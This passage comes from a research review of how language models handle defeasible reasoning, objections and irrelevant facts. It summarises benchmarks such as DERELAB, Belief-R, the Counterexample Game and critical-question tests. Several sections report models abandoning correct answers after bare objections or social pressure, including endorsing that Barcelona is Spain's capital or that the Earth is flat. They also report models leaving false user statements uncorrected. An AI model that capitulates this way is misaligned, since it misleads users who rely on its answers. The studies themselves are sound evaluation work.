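A system that joins a model to a solver can extract the wrong arguments and attacks from the text, or it can have the right ones and calculate the wrong result. A tester can measure calculation errors by giving a model the correct graph of arguments and attacks, and extraction errors by running a reliable solver on the model's own graph.

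Han and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the calculation and the list of arguments each matter. Qnt-Arg was 3.3 points more accurate when a program did the calculation than when a language model gave its own answer using the same arguments, ratings and first guess. How the system found the arguments made a bigger difference. Without the first guess and the separate ratings, Qnt-Arg works much like ArgLLM, except that it takes its arguments from the speakers' perspectives, and this version was still 7.7 points more accurate than ArgLLM. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that improving the list of arguments can increase accuracy more than improving the arithmetic.

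Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in ArgGYM, was better at translating the English descriptions than at calculating the results. It turned 99.2% of the descriptions into theories that gave the right status for every claim. When it had to work out the statuses itself, in the status query, it got them all right in only 61.7% of problems. The two tasks use different theories, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this model should translate such a description and leave the statuses to a solver. Weaker models would gain less from using a solver because they make more translation errors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash translated 67.5% of the descriptions correctly, and the best Qwen model translated about a third.

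Those English descriptions are much easier to translate than ordinary prose. A program writes them from templates that express the premises, rules, conflicts and preferences, so the model only has to recognise what each sentence does. In a real argument about a bridge, people rarely write "this premise conflicts with that one", so the reader has to work out that a faulty gauge matters and a coat of paint doesn't.

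Small errors in extraction can also add up. Five arguments have 20 possible attacks between them, counting each direction separately. If a model judges each attack correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole graph right only 36% of the time. Some mistakes don't affect the status of the claim in question, but the solver can't correct the ones that do.

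## Do models revise a conclusion when, and only when, it is defeated?

A solver can compute that a conclusion no longer stands, but a model in a conversation also has to stop asserting it. Researchers have tested whether models do this, and whether they keep their conclusions when an objection is bad. The tests use invented objects, everyday generalisations and users who object without giving a reason.

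### One new fact at a time

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) generates conversations about made-up things, such as Zibbers, so that background knowledge doesn't help. Each conversation opens with general rules and a hypothesis. The model then gets one new fact per turn and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the information so far supports the hypothesis. A program computes the correct answer for every turn.

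In the default reasoning problems, the rules form a chain. For example, the Zibber is red, red objects are generally cubic, cubic objects are generally heavy, and the hypothesis is that the Zibber is heavy. An update can confirm a link in the chain, break one or add unrelated information. Some conversations test reinstatement, in which a less reliable expert claims that a link is blocked and a more reliable expert supplies a rule that bypasses that link. The model also labels each update as strengthening, weakening or not affecting the support for the hypothesis. In the inheritance problems, a property passes down a family tree of categories unless an exception blocks it.

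The researchers sort most updates into five conditions, based on the model's own previous answer and what the new fact does:

- The model answered "yes", and the fact supports the hypothesis.
- The model answered "yes", and the fact defeats the hypothesis.
- The model answered "no", and the fact sounds negative but changes nothing, because the hypothesis had already lost its support.
- The model answered "no", and the fact is neutral and changes nothing.
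- The model answered "unknown", and the fact counts for or against the hypothesis.

A model that never changed its mind would do very well on confirming updates and get every defeating update wrong. Some of the results for default reasoning look like that:

| Model | Confirming updates answered correctly | Defeating updates answered correctly | Defeating updates labelled "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|
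| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% |

The researchers call the gap between the first two columns confirmation bias. The gap was usually smaller in inheritance problems, where GPT-5.1 answered 71.2% of defeating updates correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 99.7% correctly.

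Extended thinking, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, cut Qwen3-32B's gap between confirming and defeating updates in default reasoning from 67 percentage points to less than one. Most of the reduction came from better performance on defeating updates, but about a seventh came from worse performance on confirming ones. GPT-5.1 ran without extended thinking, so its 3.5% may not show how well it could do with it.

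### "No" or "unknown"?

These scores depend on what counts as a correct answer. *DERELAB* describes the right response to a defeating update as a change from "yes" to "no". But suppose we learn that the Zibber isn't cubic. We lose our reason to think it is heavy, but we have no reason to think it isn't, because plenty of things that aren't cubic are heavy. The best answer to "Is the Zibber heavy?" is therefore "unknown". "No" is the best answer only if we read the question as asking whether the information still supports the hypothesis.

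The instructions for default reasoning don't specify which reading to use. The instructions for the inheritance problems do, by defining "no" as the answer when something explicitly blocks the property for the thing in question. This may be why GPT-5-mini did so much better on the inheritance problems, although they are also simpler.

It therefore matters whether the wrong answers were "yes" or "unknown". The paper describes models that recognise a weakening update and still answer "yes", but its appendices give only the share of correct answers and don't break down the wrong ones. They do report how often a model ended with its original answer when the correct answer had changed by the end. GPT-5-mini did this in only 2.0% of such default reasoning cases. We would expect a much higher figure if it had kept answering "yes" after four out of five defeating updates, so many of its wrong answers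 were probably "unknown".

If so, GPT-5-mini's 95.4% and 20.3% are consistent with each other. A model that labels an update as weakening and moves from "yes" to "unknown" has done what Pollock would recommend. The researchers call the mismatch knowing without outputting, but it may largely be a disagreement about what "no" means.

GPT-5.1's errors are harder to defend, because it ended with its original answer in 43.3% of the cases where it should have changed it. Some of those errors could still be "unknown" answers, though. The two Llama models answered "unknown" so often that the researchers describe it as evasion. Reporting how often each model still answers "yes" after a defeat would settle this, since that answer is wrong on either reading.

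The model normally answers the question about the hypothesis before it labels the update, and a model that has just answered "no" can easily add that the update was weakening. To test whether this explains the correct labels, the researchers reversed the order for six models. Gemma 4 31B's correct "weakening" labels fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80.3% to 41.4%. A correct label given after the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the update beforehand.

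The gap between confirming and defeating updates persisted after the reversal, staying about the same for Gemma 4 31B and growing for the other five models. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters went from no gap to one of 26 points. But the six models did not include GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, so the reversal doesn't explain the mismatches in their scores.

### Facts that should change nothing

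Some updates sounded negative but should have had no effect. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 83.9% of these as weakening, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers treat this as a reaction to negative wording, which is plausible, but the label is sometimes reasonable, because a second defeater can make a conclusion harder to reinstate without changing its current status. If we already know that an inspector's gauge was faulty, learning that the inspector also skipped half the girders doesn't change whether we should rely on the pass, but proof of recalibration would no longer be enough to restore our reliance on it.

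The tests with family trees give clearer evidence. If tools are generally made of titanium, and Atools and Deraws are two kinds of tool, an exception for Deraws shouldn't change the conclusion that Atools are made of titanium. On the easier problems, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of updates about another branch of the tree, while GPT-5.1 did so after 0.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence in the correct answer also changed more after irrelevant updates than after relevant ones.

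A model that keeps its answer can still be wrong, though. The smallest Gemma model rarely switched to a wrong answer after an irrelevant update, but it was right on only 45% of these turns because it often already had a wrong answer and kept it.

GPT-5.1 is therefore very good at ignoring facts about the wrong branch but, at least by this scoring, very poor at responding to facts that break a chain. A test with only one of these kinds of update would have made the model look very good or very poor overall.

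### Birds, essays and libraries

Natural-language tests of this skill go back to δ-NLI, which Rudinger and colleagues published in 2020. Like *DERELAB*'s question about labels, it tests whether a model can tell information that strengthens a conclusion from information that weakens it, but not whether the model would give up the conclusion.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly", in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). On fifteen uncontroversial patterns of inference, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, though both models are now old. The better models usually ignored irrelevant facts, and nearly all of them handled direct defeat, where the premises state that Tweety is a bird but doesn't fly.

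This looks far better than the results in *DERELAB*, but the test is easier in two ways. The direct defeaters deny the conclusion itself, so the model doesn't have to trace a broken chain of inference. The correct answer is also "yes" for twelve of the fifteen patterns, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%, close to the 80.1% scored by Phi-2, a small model.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the same conclusions followed *deductively*. The answer should be "no", because "Birds fly" allows exceptions. On the simplest pattern ("Birds fly", "Tweety is a bird"), models averaged 80.5% when asked about defeasible inference and 25.1% when asked about deduction. Models that did better on one version tended to do worse on the other. This suggests that many models answered "yes" to both, either because they read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" or because they ignored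 which kind of inference the question asked about.

Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among those that had scored above 75%. In the answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken inspected, some models' reasoning led them to require deductive proof. In *DERELAB*, however, extended thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy. The results may differ because prompting a model to think aloud is not the same as training it to reason at length, or because *DERELAB*'s long chains leave more to work out.

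Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built the Belief-R test from pairs of cases that look almost identical. In both members of one pair, the first two sentences establish that an essay to finish will keep a student late in the library, and that she has one. The third sentence differs:

- She will study late there "if the library stays open". This adds a requirement, so the expected answer is that she may or may not study late.
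- She will study late there "if she has some textbooks to read". This adds another reason to go, so the expected answer is that she will study late.

The two sentences have the same grammatical form, so a model has to use common sense to see which one matters. The overall score is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should change its conclusion and its accuracy on cases where it should not. The models tested included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, and the best scored only about 50%. A model that never gave up a conclusion would also score 50%, with 0% on the cases that call for a change and 100% on the rest. Most of the smaller models did score close to 0% on the cases that call for a change. Models that did better on these usually did worse on the rest.

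When a conclusion is defeated, the expected answer is "may or may not" in Belief-R but "no" in *DERELAB*, so a model that followed the same sensible policy on both tests would lose marks on one of them. Belief-R's wording is also a problem because the question is what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises are true, and by strict logic the student does study late, whatever the third sentence adds. The expected answers come from human annotators, who take the sentence about the library as a hint that it might close. A model that doesn't revise its conclusion may have missed that hint, or it may have taken "necessarily" literally.

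### Objections without reasons

Users often object without offering any defeater. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions and then sent different second messages to the same conversations. The model had 119 answers right and 81 wrong to begin with:

| The user's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
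| Objects without suggesting an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Suggests the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the 15 losses after an objection with the correct answer are scoring errors.)

The bare objection, "I think that's wrong", made the model abandon 60% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones. Tran sent it whether or not the answer was right, so it carried no information. The model had no way to detect this, and a real user's objection might be evidence of an error. If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a model that is 90% confident in its answer should drop to 75% after an objection, which is a reason to double-check but not to switch.

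Naming an answer had more effect than objecting. When the user only suggested an answer, the model accepted 70% of the correct suggestions and replaced 65% of its right answers with wrong ones, so it barely distinguished good suggestions from bad. Phi-4, another open model, did much better. When the user objected and gave an answer, Phi-4 corrected 50 of its roughly 60 wrong answers and lost only 8 of its roughly 140 right ones.

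The same Qwen model could also be very hard to correct. Asking again, up to the fifth turn of the conversation, fixed two of its 81 errors. Starting a new chat fixed none, which is unsurprising because Tran had the model always pick its most probable next word, so the same question should produce the same answer. Letting it abstain did not reliably separate good answers from bad ones. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. Telling it the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing.

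*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how models respond to a false statement when a user asks them to check it and when it appears within a request for information. Models often failed to correct errors in requests for information that they could identify when asked to check. When they did object, they mixed the correction with agreement. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. Trusting a textbook more is sensible when a model is unsure, but it is a poor reason to leave a statement uncorrected when the model can tell that the statement is false.

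Sustained pressure can make some models abandon even basic facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged such facts without offering evidence against them. Some models eventually accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain when the researchers told them that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. When the researchers argued instead that a model can't verify the sources it learned from, some models went on to state that the Earth is flat.

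Sokol and colleagues compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer, but models abandoned each of the five facts tested in at least one conversation. The researchers adapted their challenges to each model's replies and stopped when it gave in, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

They also count both endorsing the false claim and suspending judgement as giving in. Friendship is no evidence about Spain, so it justifies neither response. The argument about sources is at least an attempt at an undercutting defeater. Someone who accepted it might suspend judgement about the shape of the Earth, along with almost everything else they had learned from others, but it would give them no reason to believe that the Earth is flat.

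### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, investigated how the same model can keep its answers too stubbornly and also abandon them too easily. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then presented advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy such as 70%, and asked for a final answer. Inventing the adviser let them control what it recommended, and they also controlled whether the model could see its own first answer.

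Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Part of this difference is chance, because the model has to choose again when its first answer is hidden, and the researchers' settings allowed some randomness. But showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although a model's own earlier choice is not new evidence. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no opinion, the model never changed its answer.

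Bayes' rule shows how much the advice should matter. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so the model should still be 63% sure and keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, a difference the rule doesn't justify.

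A model can tend both to repeat its earlier answer and to give too much weight to disagreement, and the user's message determines which tendency dominates. If the user only asks again, the model repeats the answer already in the conversation. If the user disagrees, it may switch. It can do either without checking whether the answer is right. This fits Tran's results, where asking again changed almost nothing and a bare objection overturned most of the right answers. Missing knowledge probably contributes too, since a model that lacks the correct answer can't switch to it, however readily it changes its answers.

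*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure stubbornness without knowing the correct answers. A rational person who is 80% sure can't expect further evidence to make them surer on average, because if they could, they should be surer already. The score measures how much the change in a model's confidence depends on its starting confidence. For example, if claims that start at 80% end at 88% on average, and those that start at 20% end at 12%, the changes differ by 16 points and the starting levels by 60, so the score is 16/60, or about 0.27. A positive score means that the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already thought. But a score near zero doesn't rule out stubbornness, because a model that is too stubborn on some questions and too easily swayed on others could also score close to zero.

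The result also depends on how the tester measures confidence. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the same conversations a measure based on the probability the model gave to the words of its answer rose by 0.14.

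## Can models tell a valid objection from a plausible one in ordinary prose?

Most of the tests so far had an answer key, because the researchers wrote the rules that made a fact a defeater. Objections in ordinary prose have no such key, so researchers have to compare a model's judgments with people's, and even people trained to assess arguments often disagree about which objections work.

### The Counterexample Game

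Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you. A definition has to fit every case, so one valid counterexample refutes it, while an invalid one doesn't affect it.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and revise definitions. Each chain of revisions starts with a simple definition of one of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One instance of a model describes a case that the definition supposedly gets wrong, another instance revises the definition, and the process repeats. A counterexample is valid if the definition wrongly includes or excludes the case.

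Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples produced by Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus rated them too. The humans judged 32% of them valid on average, while Opus judged 60% valid. Some cases were easy. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun." They also all rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away as a counterexample to the claim that neighbours live in close proximity, because two miles can be close in the countryside.

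Another counterexample to a definition of *game* was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five humans rejected it because they didn't think such play is a game. Opus accepted it, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. This argument has some merit, since usage is good evidence of what a word means, and the fifth human found the claim plausible.

Opus erred mostly by accepting bad counterexamples, though. The five humans gave 300 verdicts in total, and Opus disagreed with 108. In 96 of those disagreements, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human had rejected. These figures imply that Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples a human had accepted and about 47% of those a human had rejected.

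Opus also rated counterexamples from later in the chains, when it was playing against itself. It judged 69% of the first objections valid, 42–50% of the next two, and 17–30% from the sixth onwards. Opus accepts more objections than people do, so the human figures would probably be lower. Some decline is expected, because a better definition has fewer flaws left to find. But the instructions asked for a counterexample at every step, so the model had to produce one even when no flaw remained.

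The models then revised the definitions to answer these objections. In longer chains that mixed models from three companies, definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95 over 50 rounds. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the definitions turned into lists of special cases. Showing the models the earlier rounds didn't help.

### When the experts disagree

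The human raters often disagreed with each other too, so we can't assume their verdicts are correct. For example, one definition of *accuse* was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters called the counterexample valid, one thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition rightly included it, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

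Drucker and Mahowald measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two people who accept 32% and 60% of counterexamples at random will agree 46% of the time. Opus and the humans agreed on 64% of their verdicts, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.33.

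Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each human. It was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. On one reading, Opus is as good a judge as another philosopher would be, because it agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other, and there may be no right answer where they are split.

Comparing 0.42 with the figures for human pairs favors the model. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a majority, so we would expect most competent judges to agree better with the majority than with a single person. Opus still does well in the fairer comparison with individual humans, but kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Asking more people will help if they make different mistakes, but asking Opus again won't remove a general tendency to accept too much.

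Both readings can be right. The raters also scored how important each counterexample was, and Opus's scores correlated at 0.59 with the humans' combined scores. So Opus seems to be reasonably good at telling which objections are better, but to accept too many as valid. If so, a stricter cut-off might fix much of the problem.

Experts can disagree even when a question has an answer. In *ReviewScore* (2025), annotators judged whether points in peer reviews were misinformed, with moderate agreement overall (0.489 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance). Most of the disagreements came from annotators who knew less about the paper's subject. Finding better-qualified judges makes more sense in that case than counting every verdict equally. For *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven machine-learning papers for soundness, severity and connection to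 the paper's claims. They agreed with each other at 0.597 and with a model at 0.624, so models can match experts on some kinds of criticism.

More specific questions can also help. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments in areas such as ethics and decision theory. Raters scored separately how central each critique's target is to the argument and how successfully the critique attacks it. When their ratings differed widely, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating alongside the original. Comparing the two helps distinguish oversights from lasting disagreements, although one person supplied most of the ratings.

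One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because premise 1 contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects all morality could accept it. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content". According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. All three experts gave that critique full marks.

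Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a judge who asked only whether it fails would accept both. The experts readily agreed that only one critique works, which makes this a clearer error than the make-believe case. It was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, so it doesn't show how often the model goes wrong. Extended reasoning usually didn't improve the scores of the models tested, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Worked examples led models to think more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

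### Ranking the arguments in a debate

A judge of a whole debate has to work out which arguments answer which and how good each one is. Sanayei and colleagues tested whether models can do this by removing the arrows from argument graphs and giving models only the numbered arguments, in their original order. The models ranked the arguments from strongest to weakest, and the researchers compared their rankings with those from QuAD, the scoring formula described earlier. The debates came from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and from Debatepedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against proposals.

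This table gives the average rank correlation for four models, where 1 means the same order as QuAD and 0 means no relationship:

| Prompt | Debatepedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One example | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

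With the step-by-step prompts, models had to list the attacks and supports before ranking anything. They identified these links much better with three worked examples than with none, which probably explains some of the improvement in the rankings.

Models did worse on long debates. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the act of the play with 11 arguments, 0.33 for the act with 39, and 0.28 for the act with 33. The order of the arguments also affected the results, although it has no effect on QuAD. When the researchers shuffled the Debatepedia arguments without changing the links between them, Llama 3 70B's correlation with the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34. With the plain prompt, models also matched QuAD much better on short arguments than on most longer ones.

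A low correlation with QuAD doesn't always mean that a model made a mistake. The researchers gave every argument the same starting weight, so the QuAD ranking depends only on the pattern of attacks and supports. If nobody answers a ridiculous objection, it counts as much against an argument as a strong one. But the plain prompt told models to consider logical strength as well as attacks and supports, so a model that noticed the objection was ridiculous could score lower for following its instructions.

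The four models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all now old. The closest follow-up with newer models, *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), measured agreement among models rather than with QuAD. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. On average, two models put about a third of the pairs of arguments in opposite orders. In one debate with 20 arguments, five of the models ranked the same argument for requiring search warrants anywhere from 5th to 20th.

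The researchers then asked each model only how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and used a formula to turn the answers into a ranking. Two models now disagreed about the order of only 19% of pairs of arguments, and all six ranked the argument about warrants first or second. Explaining the intended standard to the models before they ranked the arguments didn't have this effect, and in the debates with several turns it reduced their agreement almost to chance.

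Misra and colleagues' standard is how well an argument withstands the attacks in the debate. In the simplest form of this standard, an argument passes if something attacks each of its attackers. This is more lenient than the grounded rule. The bridge inspection argument would pass because the recalibration answers the objection that the gauge was faulty, even if we then learned that the recalibration certificate belonged to another gauge. The formula reduces this problem by giving less weight to a reply that is itself under attack.

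Agreement among models also doesn't show that they are accurate, since they can share a mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with one another on how comprehensive the reasoning was (alpha 0.41) far more than three human annotators did (0.09), yet each model's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the humans' average. The low human alpha exaggerates the annotators' disagreement. They were usually within one point of each other on a five-point scale, and when most scores are close together, alpha can be low even if the raters nearly agree.

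### Questions that could challenge an argument

Whether an objection is "valid" or an argument "strong" is very open to interpretation. A narrower task is to find questions whose answers could weaken a particular argument. Suppose someone skipped sunscreen yesterday, came to no harm, and concludes that you can skip it today. Good questions would be whether today's weather is similar and whether your skin is like theirs.

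Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built a test from 220 real contributions to debates and online discussions, with about 5,000 questions that journalists and fact-checkers had sorted into three categories:

- **Useful:** the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text.
- **Unhelpful:** the question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
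- **Invalid:** the question can't be used to challenge the arguments, for instance because it is unrelated, too general or badly reasoned.

One speaker argues that money didn't flow into industry in the developed world because industry there wasn't profitable enough. A useful question is whether anything else could explain where the money went. Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, and the question "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" is invalid.

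A question is useful if at least one possible answer would damage the argument, as in the test of relevance for incomplete frameworks. The actual answer doesn't have to defeat the argument. For example, asking whether the weather has changed since yesterday is useful even if it turns out to be the same.

The annotators had to give a reason whenever they rejected a question, and they revised their guidelines over three rounds. Their kappa reached 0.54, well above that of any pair of philosophers in the Counterexample Game. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but having written guidelines probably helped the annotators agree.

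In a 2025 competition on this test, 13 teams entered systems that had to write three questions for each of 34 texts. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* that 67.6% of the winner's questions were useful, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. Some failures were basic. Many systems made up which trade agreement Hillary Clinton meant when she referred to one without naming it. In another text, a debate moderator accused Donald Trump of lying, and many systems wrote questions that challenged Trump instead of the moderator's argument.

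Models did far worse at sorting questions than at writing them. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave three models the guidelines and asked them to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, and none reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels. The researchers also asked models to match each new question to a human-labelled one that asked for the same information, if there was one, and gave the new question that label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this matching, reaching a kappa of 0.57 with a person doing the same task, but it could not judge whether the answer to a question would matter.

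Several teams in the competition also found that their classifiers labelled most questions useful, much as Opus was too lenient with counterexamples. But every team that used a model to rank or filter its questions reported an improvement. The winning system had GPT-4o write eight questions for each text and then choose the best three. Choosing requires only judging which questions are better, whereas labelling also requires judging how good a question must be to count as useful. These models are also old, and current ones may judge that better.

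### Which differences between cases matter?

Lawyers in the United States often argue from precedent, so a standard objection is that the earlier case was different. Any two cases differ in many ways, and most of the differences don't justify a different outcome. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model of trade secret law to test whether language models can find the differences that do.

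The test describes each case as a list of factors that favour the plaintiff or the defendant, and a diagram shows which broader legal concerns each factor supports. Suppose a company won an earlier case partly because its employees had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company in the present case had no such agreements. The defendant can emphasise this difference if nothing else in the present case shows that the company protected its secrets. The company can downplay the difference if another fact shows that it did, such as that it kept the plans in a locked room.

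A difference is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. Sometimes one side can emphasise a difference and the other can still downplay it, because a factor can support several concerns and the company may have an alternative for only some of them. Under the rules, if the locked room supports a concern only weakly, it doesn't count when a factor on the other side bears strongly on the same concern.

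Five reasoning models and one model without extended reasoning attempted 253 problems of each kind:

| Task | Reasoning models | Qwen3 without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences that could weaken the comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether a given difference can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant differences | 11–34% | 0% |

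Every model could find the differences, but none could reliably identify which ones mattered. The models were given a list of coded factors with explicit rules, which is easier than reading two judgments and working out the factors. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

The fall on the last task is partly due to the scoring, because an answer counts only if the whole list is right. The reasoning version of Qwen3 got 79% on the second task. If a problem has four differences to check and the model's mistakes are independent, it should get all four right about 38% of the time, which is close to the 34% it scored on the last task. The scoring doesn't explain GPT-5's result, because it got 92% on the second task and by the same calculation should have got about 72% on the last, but no model scored above 34%.

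Zhang and colleagues also found that models wrote more when they were wrong. GPT-5 used 45% more reasoning on its wrong answers to the second task than on its right ones. Harder problems probably led to both more reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't mean that reasoning made the answers worse. Qwen3 did much better with extended reasoning than without it.

In one of the problems, OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss-120b considered a factor that favoured the plaintiff and appeared only in the present case. It looked for a factor in the earlier case that supported the same legal issue, found none and concluded that the difference was significant. But the earlier case did contain one, on another branch of the diagram. The model identified the objection and applied the right rule for answering it, but let the objection stand because it missed that factor.

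## Are models misled by true facts that do not settle the question?

To test whether a model ignores facts that don't matter, researchers can add an irrelevant fact to a problem with a known answer.

### Facts that a problem doesn't need

Suppose a crew paints 12 metres of railing a day for 5 days, and five metres of the railing are rustier than the rest. The rust doesn't change the total of 60 metres painted, but a model that assumes every number matters might subtract 5. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built the GSM-IC test by adding irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell sharply, though telling models to ignore irrelevant information helped. GSM-NoOp followed in 2024, with additions that sound relevant to the calculation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted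 by Irrelevant Context?*, found that distractors affected both which steps models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, even on problems unlike those in training.

Irrelevant text still lowers recent models' accuracy on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Adding the passage, typically only 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

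| Type of model | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| Has no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences in points lost are small enough to be chance. But a distraction can only make a model lose answers it would otherwise have got right. The last column, which I calculated from the others, shows the share of those answers that each model lost, and the models that reason lost a smaller share. This isn't strong evidence that reasoning helps, because the models differ in many other ways and only five have no reasoning mode.

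Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the passage. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 84.6% of responses with the passage and 85.9% without it. A reviewer who checked only for this would therefore miss most of the errors the passage caused. The experiment had no version with neutral padding, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the passage's apparent relevance and how much from the extra text.

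Other tests give mixed results. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), irrelevant content barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's causal reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning made many other models more robust. But in *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, reasoning models were usually less robust to noise than other models, and often made up explanations that gave the noise a meaning. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring irrelevant facts in *DERELAB*, where the stated rules determine what is relevant. Ignoring such facts is probably harder when a model has to work out relevance for itself.

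### What makes a document convincing?

A model often has to weigh documents that contradict each other. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models two web passages with opposite answers and recorded which answer each model gave. Then they edited the passages to see what changed the models' answers.

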